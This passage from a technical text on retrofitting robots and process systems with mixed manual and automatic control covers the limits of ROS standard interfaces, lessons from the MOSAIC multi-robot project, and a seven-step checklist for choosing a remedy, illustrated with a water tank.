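Robots built from ROS modules seem to avoid many of the obstacles to a retrofit. Their programs already exchange commands and data in common formats, so an engineer can read a robot's position or send its wheels a speed without opening any other program. Standard interfaces do remove a lot of work, but only part of each obstacle:

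| Obstacle | What a standard interface provides | What the engineer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| No separate command | A route and a format for commands to each module | Decide which command takes effect, and work out the effects on other parts |
| Only one way to do the task | An easier way to add or replace a module | Write the other ways, and the conditions for starting each one |
| No view of the software's state | A common way to publish data | Make the software record its goal and current step, and check that they are right |
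| Unsafe handovers | A way to tell each module who has control | Check what the person has changed, and reset outdated values |
| No approval for mixed control | Smaller parts to test | Test the combinations and get them approved |

MOSAIC is a fair test of the objection because it is recent, modular and based on standard interfaces. Even so, Oberacker and colleagues write that integrating different robots this way is "seldom straightforward". The robots' abilities differed so much that they were hard to fit to one set of interfaces. The team would have preferred nearly identical software on every robot, with differences only at driver level, but someone retrofitting an old machine can rarely arrange that.

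A standard format also doesn't make the data correct. The software on Husky, a wheeled robot, reported that the robot spent 80.8% of the mission planning, but for much of that time it was taking measurements. The software had probably missed a confirmation that the robot had claimed an objective. An operator who trusted the reported status might have interrupted the robot while it was working normally.

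ROS 2 can guarantee delivery by resending lost messages, but over the wireless link this caused long delays, even for messages sent without the guarantee. The team found it better to let some messages get lost. A manually driven robot should therefore stop by itself when commands no longer arrive, because a single "stop" message could be lost.

Many old systems have no such interfaces. The tank's program would need a wrapper before any ROS module could communicate with it, and the wrapper could publish only what the engineer can measure or infer from outside the program.

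### Checks before choosing a remedy

An engineer can do most of the following checks before writing new software. They are in this order because an early answer can make later checks unnecessary.

1. Find out which part operators want to take over, how often and for how long. If this is rare, and one person can run the whole system by hand for that long, keep only the manual and automatic modes. On the tank, an operator with hand controls could set the pump to 3 litres a minute and the heater to 6.3 kilowatts, and watch the level for ten minutes. Two modes are also enough if stopping the system is harmless. They are safer than more levels if a fault can become dangerous before a person has had time to understand the situation.
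2. Trace every route by which a command can reach that part. If an operator's command can't reach it, or the engineer can't block the program's commands, the hardware has to change first.
3. Leave the system in a state that a person might leave it in, then start the program, on a simulator if there is one. For the tank, this could mean 50 litres of water and a half-open drain valve. If the program copes, a wrapper may be enough. If it repeats steps that a person has finished, and the wrapper can't make this harmless, the task layer has to be replaced.
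4. Look for pairs of program states that produce the same readings. If confusing two of them could hurt someone and no extra sensor can tell them apart, a wrapper is not enough.
5. If a wrapper is not enough, test whether each skill can start, stop and accept a new target without the old task layer. Keep the skills that pass. If most of them fail, a redesign will probably cost less than repairing them one by one.
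6. Estimate the cost of testing, approving and maintaining the new levels, and compare it with the working time and stoppages they would save. If the cost is higher, keep the two modes and spend the money on a better display.
7. Try the remedy on one subsystem with the old controls still in place. Make the new software fail during a handover, and check that the operator can get back to manual control. Extend it to other subsystems only if operators use the new level in their normal work.
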